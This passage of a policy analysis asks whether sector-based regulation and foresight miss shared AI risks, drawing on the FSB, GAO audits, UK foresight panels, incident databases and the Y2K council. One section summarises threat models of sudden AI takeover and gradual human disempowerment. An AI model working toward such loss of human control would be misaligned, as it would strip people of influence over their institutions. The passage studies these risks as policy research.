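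Critics dispute how much this harms applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and warns against a quick analogy with farming. Kim and colleagues mention theoretical work in which monoculture helps applicants on average, because employers still fill roughly the same number of jobs and the people they all want have more offers to choose from. That may be right about the number of people hired, but it is less reassuring for somebody whom every employer rejects for the same mistaken reason. Bias varies between firms when people screen applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that 21 per cent of American firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant who faced bias at one firm could try another.

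These studies are all tests or simulations, so they do not show how many real applicants have been shut out. They do weaken the case for using more AI suppliers to address the ten-sector problem. If the ten sectors used three suppliers rather than one, a breakdown at one supplier would affect fewer sectors, but a mistake shared by all three models could still affect all ten.

### Harm that accumulates without a disaster

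Some harms may never produce a single incident that a regulator would investigate. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the second, many smaller problems, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and insecure computer systems, gradually weaken a society's institutions. Eventually a shock that the society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

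Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence even if no AI system ever seized power. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they have less reason to do so. A government that raised most of its revenue from a few AI companies might be less responsive to voters, as some governments with large oil revenues are. Losing influence in one area could also deepen losses in another, since companies can use economic power to influence laws and the media.

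If this argument is correct, government by sector would face a severe test. A labour ministry would record a gradual fall in employment, a media regulator would record more machine-made content, and a tax authority would record a change in who pays tax. Each might consider the change it recorded manageable, and might be right if that were the only change.

One objection is that societies adapt. Voters who dislike these changes have years to respond, and if AI systems do what people ask, people can use them to protect their own interests. Electricity and computing also removed many jobs without making governments indifferent to the public. Kulveit and colleagues respond that competition discourages restraint, because a company or country that keeps people in roles that AI fills better may lose to one that replaces them. Sceptics could reply that countries have often kept expensive protections,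 such as pensions and limits on working hours, despite competition.

It is also hard to say what would disprove an account in which each step looks minor. Two useful figures to follow would be the share of national income that goes to workers and the share of tax revenue that comes from them. If both held steady as AI use spread, the account would look weaker. Earlier technologies give some reason to doubt it, but none of them could replace people in nearly every role.

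### What financial authorities know about AI suppliers

Finance is probably the best-observed sector, because banks and insurers already report to supervisors in detail. Early in 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, asked its members how they monitor AI and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. According to the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a large majority collected some data on the use of AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often.

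The authorities knew much less about shared risks. Few collected any data on whether AI was leading financial firms to make the same trades at the same time. The FSB could not offer a direct measure of this and said there was still little evidence of an effect on markets. It cited a working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that found trading volumes and price movements changed during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that many investors were relying on the same tool, but does not show that it gave them all the same advice.

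Some of the best figures on suppliers come from British surveys by the Bank of England and the FCA, which the FSB summarises. Outside companies implemented 17 per cent of the AI uses that financial firms reported in 2022 and 33 per cent in 2024. Over the same period, the three most common suppliers of AI models increased their share of all the suppliers that firms named from 18 to 44 per cent. The top three cloud companies provided about three-quarters of cloud services.

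Firms rated only about 16 per cent of externally implemented systems as highly important to their business. These ratings have the same weakness as the ten risk registers. A bank may be right that it could manage for a day without its AI assistant, but its answer does not cover a day when several hundred other firms lose theirs too. The FSB found little evidence that authorities had examined in depth whether firms could switch suppliers.

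The authorities often have no legal power over AI suppliers, and the surveys generally do not cover them. Organizations also describe the same arrangement differently. A bank or hospital that modifies a model it obtained elsewhere may report the model as its own or as a supplier's.

The FSB's respondents were probably better informed than most. Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that in a later Cambridge survey of 130 central banks and financial authorities, only 24 per cent collected data on the industry's use of AI, and another 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Finance is the best-observed sector, so regulators of schools or retailers probably know less.

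### How regulators responded to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations for defensive use. City AM's *Andrew Bailey steers push for Anthropic to meet global watchdog over Mythos* quotes the company's announcement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Hospitals, power companies and banks all use that software, so the risk crossed sectors.

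American officials went to the banks first. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell privately briefed the heads of five systemically important banks, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that the meeting was urgent but also convenient, since many of the executives were already in Washington. The meeting took place about two months before the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models.

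In Britain, advice to the whole economy came a month before the joint statement on finance.

| Date in 2026 | Who gave advice | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Technology secretary and security minister | Business leaders in every sector |
| 21 April | Ofcom | Companies it supervises as operators of essential services |
| 14 May | Information Commissioner's Office | All organisations |
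| 15 May | Bank of England, FCA and Treasury | All regulated financial firms and market infrastructures |

In their letter *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that criminals would target companies "of every size, in every sector", and asked boards to discuss cyber risk and adopt existing government security schemes. Six days later, Natalie Black of Ofcom sent operators of essential services a letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (2026), telling them to assess the risks from advanced models under the security duties they already had. Ofcom sent a similar letter to telecoms providers, according to ISPreview (2026). The ICO, the data protection regulator, then published *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

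Regulation Tomorrow (2026) dates the financial statement to 15 May. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury addressed it to all regulated firms, not only banks, and to financial market infrastructures such as payment systems. They told firms to fix flaws faster, check the outside software they rely on and prepare for recovery. They said the statement introduced no new expectations.

Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20 in August. He asked governments to support the safe release of AI models and financial firms to make sure that critical suppliers could withstand disruption (FSB, 2026). He warned that the danger to market confidence was greater because those suppliers are "highly concentrated" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). Financial authorities could not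 control the release of models, so the FSB could only consider action within its mandate. The law firm Linklaters describes a separate FSB consultation on 12 practices that financial firms could adopt.

In November, British financial regulators published further cyber practices for banks and insurers, including making boards responsible for cybersecurity (Shepherd, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, 2026). These too were non-binding, according to *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026).

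The response to Mythos is evidence against the strongest claims that government organised by sector misses shared risks. British officials noticed a risk common to all sectors and wrote to all of them within about a week. But Anthropic had announced the danger, the AI Security Institute could test the model, and the National Cyber Security Centre already advised organisations of every kind. Officials would not have all these advantages with a fault that no developer announced.

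### Which risks sectors already manage

Many officials think that AI mostly enlarges risks that sectors already manage. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that AI-driven attacks called for the same defences as ordinary ones. Oezcan (2025), a member of the FSB's staff, told a seminar that existing frameworks addressed many of the vulnerabilities, though gaps in the data called for more work. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), likewise treats existing rules on cybersecurity and suppliers as still relevant.

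Sector regulators are familiar with a large share of the harm that AI could do. A bank that leaves known flaws in its software is vulnerable whether a person or an AI finds them. Insurers have always dealt with forged claims, and hospitals with wrong notes. In such cases the sector regulator already has the legal powers, records and experienced staff to respond.

AI can still overwhelm familiar defences by working faster. According to Kendall and Jarvis, the AI Security Institute estimated in April that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Hodge (2026) reports in *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with* that by October the FCA was warning that firms' existing controls could not keep up. A bank that takes a month to install a security update may be following sound procedures that are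 now too slow. Its own regulator can still see this and demand a change.

Even a regulator with complete knowledge of its own sector would miss some risks, because the information needed to see them is in other sectors or with the supplier. The register that shows 2 per cent would still be correct, the 40 incidents would still be too few to investigate, and a single employer's rejections would still look ordinary. Every sector already relies on a common supplier in the electricity grid, but governments have long regulated the grid as essential infrastructure, while AI laboratories are mostly bound by general law and their own promises.

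Financial authorities that the FSB interviewed preferred rules that apply to any technology, and planned to write separate rules for AI only if that became necessary. This approach seems reasonable for a bank's own security and record-keeping, but it is harder to defend for trading. The authorities have little data on whether AI is leading firms to make similar trades, so they might not know when separate rules become necessary.

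## What sector-by-sector risk assessment and foresight have recorded

An exercise in early 2024 came close to testing how well US sector agencies detect the risks of AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess those risks. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors, such as dams, energy and health care, and one subsector, elections. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, then checked all 17.

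### The audit of 17 assessments

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) evaluates risk assessments against six activities from federal guidance on assessing risk. It marks an activity as fully addressed only if an assessment covered every element of it.

| Activity | Fully addressed | Partially addressed | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented the method | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identified uses of AI | 17 | 0 | 0 |
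| Identified potential risks | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Evaluated the level of risk | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identified ways to reduce risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Matched those measures to risks | 0 | 7 | 10 |

None of the 17 assessments was complete. Most described threats, weaknesses and the damage that could follow, but only one estimated how likely any of it was. None of the agencies could work out the level of a risk, which depends on both its likelihood and the damage, so they had little basis for deciding which protective measures mattered most. One assessment mentioned several strategies for keeping networks reliable but named none of them.

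These results seem to reflect the guidance that sector agencies received rather than an inability to judge the risks of a general-purpose technology. Most agencies followed guidance and a template from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or the matching of measures to risks. No agency completed these three activities. The template did have sections for the method, the uses of AI and ways to reduce risks, and at least 15 of the 17 assessments were complete on each.

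The agencies also blamed the 90-day deadline and a lack of data. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinated the work, pointed out that infrastructure operators had little history with AI from which to estimate risks. An estimate of likelihood made in three months from almost no data might have been little better than a guess, and leaving it out may have been more honest.

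CISA was the lead agency for nine of the 17 assessments, so they also can't be counted as 17 separate tests. The scores varied little, and the variation does not suggest that expertise made much difference. The information technology sector, which includes many suppliers of AI, got the same scores as the dams sector. Financial services, which has unusually detailed supervision, completed one fewer activity than either.

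The audit measured whether the assessments were complete, not whether they identified the right risks. None of the six activities involved checking whether several sectors relied on the same AI supplier, so an agency could have received the top rating on all six for its work on hospitals and still missed a supplier whose breakdown would stop ten sectors at once. Outsiders cannot check whether any agency noticed such a supplier, because GAO treated the contents of the assessments as potentially sensitive and did not link its detailed findings to particular sectors.

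### The Homeland Security analysis

The department's own cross-sector analysis is a better comparison, because it should have filled in the omissions if dividing the work by sector had caused them.

DHS (2024) announced the analysis on 29 April as part of new safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, called the analysis the first of its kind, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. CISA had compiled it from the sector assessments, which together contained more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, and sorted these uses into ten categories, including forecasting, physical security and customer service.

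Combining the assessments revealed patterns that no single agency could have established. GAO reports that most sectors had adopted AI mainly for tasks they had already partly automated. Agencies across the sectors also expected attackers to use AI to extend their existing methods, and many proposed the same defences, such as checking training data and having people monitor automated processes.

The combined analysis could not include likelihoods that the agencies had never estimated. In November 2024 DHS published another cross-sector document, a framework of responsibilities for AI in critical infrastructure, and CISA officials told the auditors that it also covered the level of impact but not the likelihood. Officials working across sectors and officials working within them both left out likelihood, which is fairly strong evidence that the sector boundaries did not cause the omission.

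The analysis grouped risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. CISA had given the agencies a preliminary version of these categories in December 2023, after a workshop on cross-sector risks. A breakdown at a shared supplier could count as a design failure, but agencies could apply all three categories without looking for one.

DHS had a reason to keep some of the work in the sectors. Its April guidelines, *Mitigating AI Risk*, call AI risks to infrastructure "highly contextual" and advise owners to consider their own circumstances.

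Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* describes how DHS's November framework assigned voluntary responsibilities to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. This division by role includes AI laboratories, which a sector assessment can easily leave out because they do not run dams or hospitals.

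### The end of the yearly assessments

Biden's order required new assessments every year. In August 2024 CISA issued a better template, which included cross-sector risks and suggested using percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk and recommended that DHS correct this quickly. DHS agreed and planned to finish by 31 March 2025, two months after the second round of assessments was due.

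President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, days before that second round was due. In March another executive order began a review of infrastructure policy, and DHS paused the wider programme that included the assessments. The recommendation was still open in February 2026, and GAO reports that the department now expects to complete it by 31 March 2027, two years after the original date.

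The agencies still have a legal duty, dating from 2021, to assess risks to their sectors, but it does not require a yearly report on AI. A change of president and a policy review interrupted the work, and could have interrupted a single national assessment just as easily. Because of the interruption, nobody knows whether a second attempt with a better template would have produced better assessments.

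### Britain's sector panels

Foresight has a longer record than AI risk assessment. In 1994 the British government launched Technology Foresight, a programme to identify the markets and technologies that would matter over the next 10 to 20 years. It appointed 15 panels, each covering a field such as chemicals, construction, financial services or transport. About 10,000 people answered questionnaires, attended workshops or helped in other ways, and the panels published some 360 recommendations in 1995.

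The panels also had to run a Delphi survey, in which organisers send experts a list of possible developments and ask questions about each, such as how feasible it is. The organisers then share the results so that the experts can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's.

An appendix to *Den teknologiske udviklings mulige miljøkonsekvenser*, published by Denmark's environment agency (Miljøstyrelsen), lists the ten highest-placed survey statements for each British panel. Nine of the 15 lists include networked computing or telecommunications. One of the nine is the chemicals list, which includes the statement that optical fibre would connect half the homes in the developed world. None of the lists contains the word "internet".

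Still, the panels knew about the internet. The information technology panel wanted the government to consider connecting every school, college and university to networks "such as SuperJanet or Internet", according to Times Higher Education's *Foresight calls for Millennium project* (1995). It also recommended an "information superhighway" initiative to develop standards for security and access. This was good foresight for a report written in 1994 and 1995, when few British homes were online.

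Because the panels worked separately, they studied the same change several times. Four of them listed working from home in their top tens.

| Panel | Statement in the survey |
|---|---|
| Construction | Better communications let more than 40 per cent of the workforce work anywhere |
| IT and electronics | 10 per cent of the workforce work remotely two days a week |
| Communications | People work from home for much of the week, using multimedia |
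| Transport | Remote working and shopping cut expected travel demand by 20 per cent |

These were possibilities for experts to judge, so they don't contradict each other. But the transport panel's figure depends on how many people work from home, and the construction and IT panels had described that very differently. A road planner would have wanted a single estimate of remote working, with its consequences for offices, networks and traffic.

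The lists also contain several things that AI now does. The IT panel's list includes cheap transcription of any speaker's voice and home cameras that recognise intruders. The learning and leisure panel's includes machine translation of text and speech, and the health panel's includes predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence. The lists do not connect these applications as products of one technology. This is a mild criticism, because in 1994 nobody knew that neural networks would achieve all four, and a panel on computing alone might have missed the connection too.

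### What the evaluations found

A steering group combined the panels' work by identifying 27 themes that cut across them, including communication with machines. The Royal Society's *Technology Foresight* (1995), a response from Britain's national academy of sciences, welcomed this as a useful tool. But the academy objected when the steering group ranked the themes, because every panel had refused to rank its own priorities.

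The Royal Society also thought that the government had drawn the boundaries between panels arbitrarily, and that topics spanning them had received too little attention. Several panels had studied each of the cross-cutting areas, generally without consulting one another. The Society wanted to keep the panels but asked for an open debate on how to define them. It also asked for a longer timetable, because the panels had taken less than a year and had reached conclusions before fully analysing their data.

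Other complaints had nothing to do with sectors. The Royal Society called the Delphi survey "largely worthless to date" and out of proportion to its cost. Almost everyone agreed that the programme had brought together people from universities, industry and government who would not normally have met. *Foresight gets praise* (Times Higher Education, 1995) reports that a parliamentary committee called the rapid completion of the first stages a "remarkable achievement", despite some flaws.

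*Science Shaping the Future?* (1997), by Parliament's science advisers at POST, reviewed what had happened to technologies that the foresight panels left out. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, appeared to be fatally handicapped in competing for funds because it was not on the priority lists. The report warned that restricting money to the listed priorities would freeze the agenda as it stood in 1994, and found that the first round had served interdisciplinary fields poorly.

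Experts in at least two sectors had apparently noticed nanotechnology. The manufacturing panel's top ten included miniaturisation "down to molecular level", and *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (Rader, 2003) reports that the materials panel is said to have been a major force behind Britain's later acceptance of the field. Nanotechnology suffered because officials then used the panels' lists to decide who could apply for money. A missing entry would have done less damage if the lists had only been advice.

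At a debate in July 2000, summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000), the advice was to pick up cross-cutting issues by reading the reports of panels outside one's own field. There were 15 reports, on subjects from food to aerospace, so few people can have done so.

### From panels to projects

The government tried to correct these problems while keeping sector panels. For the second round, which began in April 1999, it planned ten sector panels and three thematic panels on ageing, crime prevention and manufacturing (Hansard (1998)). Every panel also had members responsible for two "underpinning" technologies, information technology and biotechnology. This was close to ideal for a general-purpose technology, at least on paper, because somebody in each sector had the job of watching it.

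In June 2000 the information technology group published short stories about how people might soon work, learn and travel. One issue it raised about work was "monoculture", by which it meant dependence and vulnerability. About 25 years later, researchers used the same word to describe employers relying on the same AI.

Rader, citing the foresight researcher Ian Miles, reports that the second round nevertheless had far less impact than the first. The panels were smaller but had to supervise more than 50 task forces and over 30 outside programmes, which together produced more than 100 papers and reports. Participants praised a shared online library of past studies but apparently made little use of it. Rader suspects that the range of activities overwhelmed the members who had to coordinate them.

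The government ended the round early, after a change of chief scientific adviser, and relaunched the programme in 2002 around projects on particular questions. Hansard's *Foresight round* records the announcement of two pilots that year, one on flooding and one on cognitive systems. The second brought together people who study brains and people who build AI. Foresight (2020), the programme's own account, counts 28 major projects after the relaunch and attributes changes of approach to the policy-making culture and issues of the day.

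A project can follow a subject through every sector it affects, which a sector panel cannot easily do. For example, the flooding project could consider housing, farming and insurance together. But a project covers only the subject somebody has chosen. Miles objected in *UK Foresight* that the new activities lacked coordination and did not help the government set priorities for science as a whole. Sector panels are better at covering the full range of subjects, including dull ones that ministers are unlikely to choose.

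The closest thing to a comparison is LSE Public Policy Group's 2008 *Foresight Programme impact review*, which examined eight of the projects. Experienced observers rated the project-based programme well above its earlier versions. However, the programme itself had asked for the review, and it had changed in other ways besides its structure. The later version concentrated on a few subjects at a time, and its projects aimed to influence policy, while the panels had mainly tried to build networks and guide research spending.

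### Japan's expert surveys

Japan has run national Delphi surveys roughly every five years since the early 1970s, and they were a model for the British one. The organisers have usually divided science and technology into fields such as energy, health and information, with experts drafting topics in each. The series is long enough for researchers to check which of the forecast developments happened, which makes it a better record of expert judgement than Britain's single survey.

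For the survey published in 2010, the organisers replaced the usual fields with 12 interdisciplinary panels. The next survey returned to fields. For the one published in 2019, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy asked experts about 702 topics in seven fields, then used language-processing software to group topics with similar wording, regardless of field. Experts reviewed the groups and picked eight areas that crossed fields.

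Grouping the topics afterwards takes little effort, and it would have linked Britain's four statements about working from home. It keeps specialists in charge of topics they understand, and no one has to choose the cross-cutting subjects in advance. However, software can only group topics that some panel has already proposed. If no panel thinks an issue belongs to its field, as may happen with dependence on a shared supplier, the groups will not include it.

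No study appears to have compared the accuracy of foresight organised by sector with that of foresight organised another way, using the same question, period and budget. Britain changed its foresight programme's aims and staff along with its structure, and Japan used interdisciplinary panels only briefly. The claim that sector-based foresight overlooks general-purpose technologies therefore rests on the judgement of people like the Royal Society's council, who had seen one programme closely but had nothing to compare it with.

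### Watching producers and overlooking users

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies raise a country's power mainly when they spread beyond the industry that makes them to the rest of its economy, which takes decades. He thinks analysts often study the wrong part of the economy, and he criticises the theory that countries become powerful by dominating new "leading sectors" and taking the profits from them. People who hold this theory pay most attention to the industry that makes a technology and to how early a country gets there.

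One of Ding's main cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. American firms spread standardised, machine-based production across many industries faster than anyone else, and the United States overtook Britain even though Germany led the new chemical industry, which the leading-sector theory would treat as decisive. Ding credits American technical education, which trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, more than scientific breakthroughs.

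In contrast, Japan led in consumer electronics and in much of the semiconductor industry by the 1980s, and many Americans expected it to become the world's leading economy. Ding argues that it fell short because computers spread more widely through American businesses. He applies the argument to China, which ranks much higher on measures of innovation, such as research spending, than on measures of how widely its firms adopt new technology. Someone who looked only at China's leading companies would overestimate its economic strength.

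Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions, and the outcome of each has other explanations. Japan's financial crisis in the 1990s, for example, had causes unrelated to computers. The distinction between making a technology and using it can also mislead, since a rival may be able to cut off chips to a country that doesn't make its own, as American export controls on AI chips have shown.

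Ding's argument also applies to some critics of government by sector. Treating AI as an industry, with its own classification code and output figures, would encourage the habit he criticises, because it would count only suppliers. The British panels on retail, food and construction looked at users, so in that respect sector-based foresight was closer to Ding's advice than a single study of the computer industry would have been.

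Ding writes about economic power, which works differently from risk. Widespread use of AI creates more places where it can do harm, but a fault in a popular model begins with one developer. Regulators who watched only users could miss that fault, so they need to watch developers too.

### Where the UK risk register puts AI

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the government's assessment of emergencies that could strike the country. It lists events by type, not by sector, and gives each a worst-case scenario with scores for likelihood and impact. Each risk has a lead department. The 2025 edition includes 89 risks, from pandemics to the failure of the electricity grid.

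AI fits this format badly because it is not an event. The 2023 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or security, and left such risks to a separate process. The government published the result, the Chronic Risks Analysis, in July 2025. It describes 26 risks under seven themes and includes AI under technology and cybersecurity.

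The separation makes sense for slow changes, such as the gradual loss of human influence, that don't become emergencies on a particular date. It also keeps departments from forcing AI into one sector. But AI could also cause a sudden emergency. The register treats cyberattacks on the health system, transport, telecommunications and several other sectors as separate risks, much as the American agencies did with AI. It has no entry for a fault in one AI model that disrupts all of them on the same day, though that is the kind of event the register describes.

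Part of the obstacle is the distinction between sudden and chronic risks, which would remain even if Britain abolished every sector department. Officials could fairly easily add a scenario in which a major AI supplier breaks down, then ask each department how it would cope.

### How incident databases record sectors

Databases of AI incidents collect harms that have already happened. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit group has run since 2020. Volunteers submit news reports and other public accounts, and editors gather all the reports about one event into a single record. An incident doesn't have to belong to a sector to be included, so the database can hold cases that no regulator covers.

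Researchers add the sector later, as one of several labels on some of the records. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology designed one set of labels, which includes the sector where the AI was in use. The sector categories resemble the main divisions of the United Nations' industrial classification, such as transport or human health. A later version lets researchers choose more than one sector, and offers "other" and "unclear" for cases that fit none. Another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, labels some systems "multiple". These labels are more flexible than official industry codes.

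An unusual case can still get a misleading label. A researcher could reasonably have filed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face under information and communication, because the company hosts AI models. That label would group the attack with faulty recommendations on video websites. A banking regulator searching for financial incidents would not find it, although the same kind of agents could have attacked a bank.

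Grouping AI incidents by what went wrong, rather than by sector, can bring together similar failures from different industries. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, who worked on the AI Incident Database, proposed labels for an AI system's goal, the method it uses and the likely technical cause of its failure. With those labels, a missing allergy in a hospital's notes and a missing exclusion in an insurance summary could appear together as omissions by a text generator. The labels are harder to apply than a sector name because news stories rarely explain why a system failed, so the researcher often has to guess.

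The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds AI incidents in news reports and sorts them by industry and other categories. It handles far more cases than volunteers could, but it also depends on journalists. The number of recorded incidents may rise because AI is causing more harm or because newspapers are more interested in it, and readers cannot tell which from the counts alone.

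The databases' reliance on news reports probably hides more incidents than their sector labels do. A fatal self-driving car crash will appear in every database within days. A doctor who corrects a note that omits an allergy has no reason to tell a journalist, and 500 such corrections in 500 hospitals might not produce a single entry.

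## What cross-sector bodies and rules add, and what they cost

Sector regulators can each judge their own field correctly and still miss a fault common to all of them. Governments have tried to correct this in four ways: asking regulators to coordinate, putting a temporary office above a set of sector groups, passing laws that apply across sectors, and paying specialists to test a technology before any sector uses it. A satellite account does a similar job in statistics, but it only has to add up figures, while correcting a fault also requires someone with the power to fix it.

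| Correction | What information goes in | Who combines it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination in Britain | Regulators' plans, shared research, questions from firms | A risk team in central government and a forum of four regulators | Each regulator, within its own remit |
| American council on the year-2000 computer problem | Progress reports from agencies and trade associations | The council's chair and a small staff | The owners of the computers |
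| EU AI Act | Developers' documents and incident reports | The EU's AI Office for models, national authorities for most uses | The same bodies |
| Testing institutes | Access to models, mostly by agreement | The institute's own staff | Usually only the developer |

### Britain's central functions

The white paper that left AI to Britain's existing regulators also proposed central functions to support them. According to Real World Data Science's *£10m for UK regulators to ‘jumpstart’ AI capabilities* (2024), evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in November 2023 suggested that regulators "did not appear to know what was happening" with these functions.

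That autumn the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts. Feryal Clark, a minister, told Parliament in September 2024 that the team kept a register of individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society. Another department or a regulator is often responsible for reducing a risk, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

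Such a team could do the calculation that no sector can do alone. If it asked ten sectors which AI supplier they depended on, it might discover that their separate 2 per cent risks came largely from one company. Outsiders have had little chance to check whether it does. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, UK ministers promised consultations on the register and said that publication would begin in spring 2024. That December a member of the Lords was still asking the minister Lord Vallance whether the government intended to introduce it. In February 2026 another minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the register covered the full range of AI risks, including people losing control of AI.

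In a joint letter, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, ministers from DSIT and the business department (DBT) also directly asked 19 regulators to each publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and report on progress every year. Officials could use the plans to compare regulators, but the plans would be unlikely to show that three regulators had received similar complaints about one model.

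In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. Its duties were divided between the business and culture departments, and the AI minister moved to the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Howse and Figueiredo (2026), in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?*, report that critics feared coordination would fragment and legislation would stall, while supporters hoped the approach would eventually be more joined-up. Smakman and Davies argued in 2024 that the central functions needed a basis in statute and enough resources to last. If the team that monitors all sectors has no basis in statute, a prime minister can easily move or close it.

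### The forum of four regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) began in July 2020 as a voluntary body, according to the FCA's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*. The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a core team of 16, supported by staff at the four member regulators. That year the members surveyed 4,000 consumers and 750 firms that develop or use generative AI. The forum estimates that joint AI research alone probably saved each regulator £200,000, since each might otherwise have paid for its own.

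The forum has also published a full account of what a service cost and how long it took, which is rare among cross-sector AI bodies. For a year from April 2024, its AI and Digital Hub gave free, informal advice to firms whose products concerned at least two of the four regulators. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports 30 applications, of which nine received full answers and 11 some help. Answers took between 93 and 169 days against a target of eight weeks, so even the fastest took about two-thirds longer than planned.

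The hub cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each firm it helped. A permanent service would probably cost less per firm, because the total includes £256,000 for setup, plus marketing and an evaluation. The forum also published eight anonymous case studies that other firms can use. The outside evaluators found that firms gained confidence and saved time and money, and that one had made Britain a priority market after getting advice. They recommended keeping the hub and expanding it modestly.

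Much of the delay came from coordination. One regulator led the work on each answer, but every regulator involved had to approve it, and they differed over how much risk to take in giving advice. A single regulator would not have needed these approvals. Some applicants also did not know the rules well enough to ask a useful question, which would have been a problem for a single regulator too.

The hub was better at explaining overlapping rules than at finding faults, because firms have a reason to ask for advice when they want to launch a product but not when a product is quietly going wrong. The forum's membership also limits what it can learn, since none of its four members regulates health, education or transport. Among them, a hospital's AI note-taking assistant would mainly concern the data protection regulator.

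When the forum was new, a Lords committee worried that it had no robust way to settle conflicts between its members (IET, *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*). The forum is still voluntary. Its plan for 2026/27 includes a joint research programme and a review of regulators' tools for managing AI risks (DRCF, 2026). In June it asked consumers, firms and others which AI risks people would tolerate in exchange for the benefits (Regulation Tomorrow, *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI*, 2026), though nobody has to act on the answers.

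### The council for the year-2000 problem

Many older computers stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. The same fault existed in banks, power stations and hospitals, so it could have caused failures across the country at the same time. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and appointed John Koskinen, a former budget official, to chair it.

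Koskinen relied on existing agencies instead of building a new regulator. The council had a small staff and more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electricity, finance and telecommunications. An agency that already knew the sector led each group and worked with the sector's trade associations. The Department of Energy, for example, asked the North American Electric Reliability Council, an industry body, to survey power companies on their progress. From January 1999 the council published summaries for all the sectors, which showed where preparation lagged. Small businesses, health care providers and local governments were recurring worries.

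The council could not order a private company to repair anything. In October 1998 Congress passed a law that limited the use of companies' statements about their readiness as evidence in lawsuits, which gave them less reason to hide problems. Federal agencies faced more pressure, because the White House budget office demanded regular progress reports and a House subcommittee gave them letter grades.

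About 92 per cent of the federal government's most important systems were ready by the end of March 1999, and 99.9 per cent were ready by mid-December. There were few serious failures in the new year. One of the worst interrupted the processing of data from American spy satellites for several hours.

It is harder to say how much credit the council deserves. Large companies and agencies had started repairs before it existed, and the Commerce Department put the national cost at around $100 billion. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the worldwide spending was unnecessary, since countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems. Even if Quiggin is right about the repairs, the council was useful and inexpensive because it could tell the public which sectors were ready.

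Koskinen had advantages that an AI council would lack. Everyone knew when the failure would come and what would cause it. Engineers could test a system by setting its clock forward, and officials could measure progress by counting repaired systems. Most owners could repair or replace their own machines. His council could close in 2000, so nobody had to decide how a permanent office would share power with the agencies.

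Any update to an AI model may introduce a fault, and a hospital that finds one cannot repair the model. In the American AI risk assessments of 2024, sector agencies reported to a central body much as they had in 1999 for the Year 2000 computer problem, but this time they had no deadline, no agreed fault to fix and no count of finished repairs. The Year 2000 council's method is better suited to a smaller task. A temporary office could ask every sector which AI suppliers it depends on and how it would manage without them, publish the answers, and then close.

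### The EU AI Act

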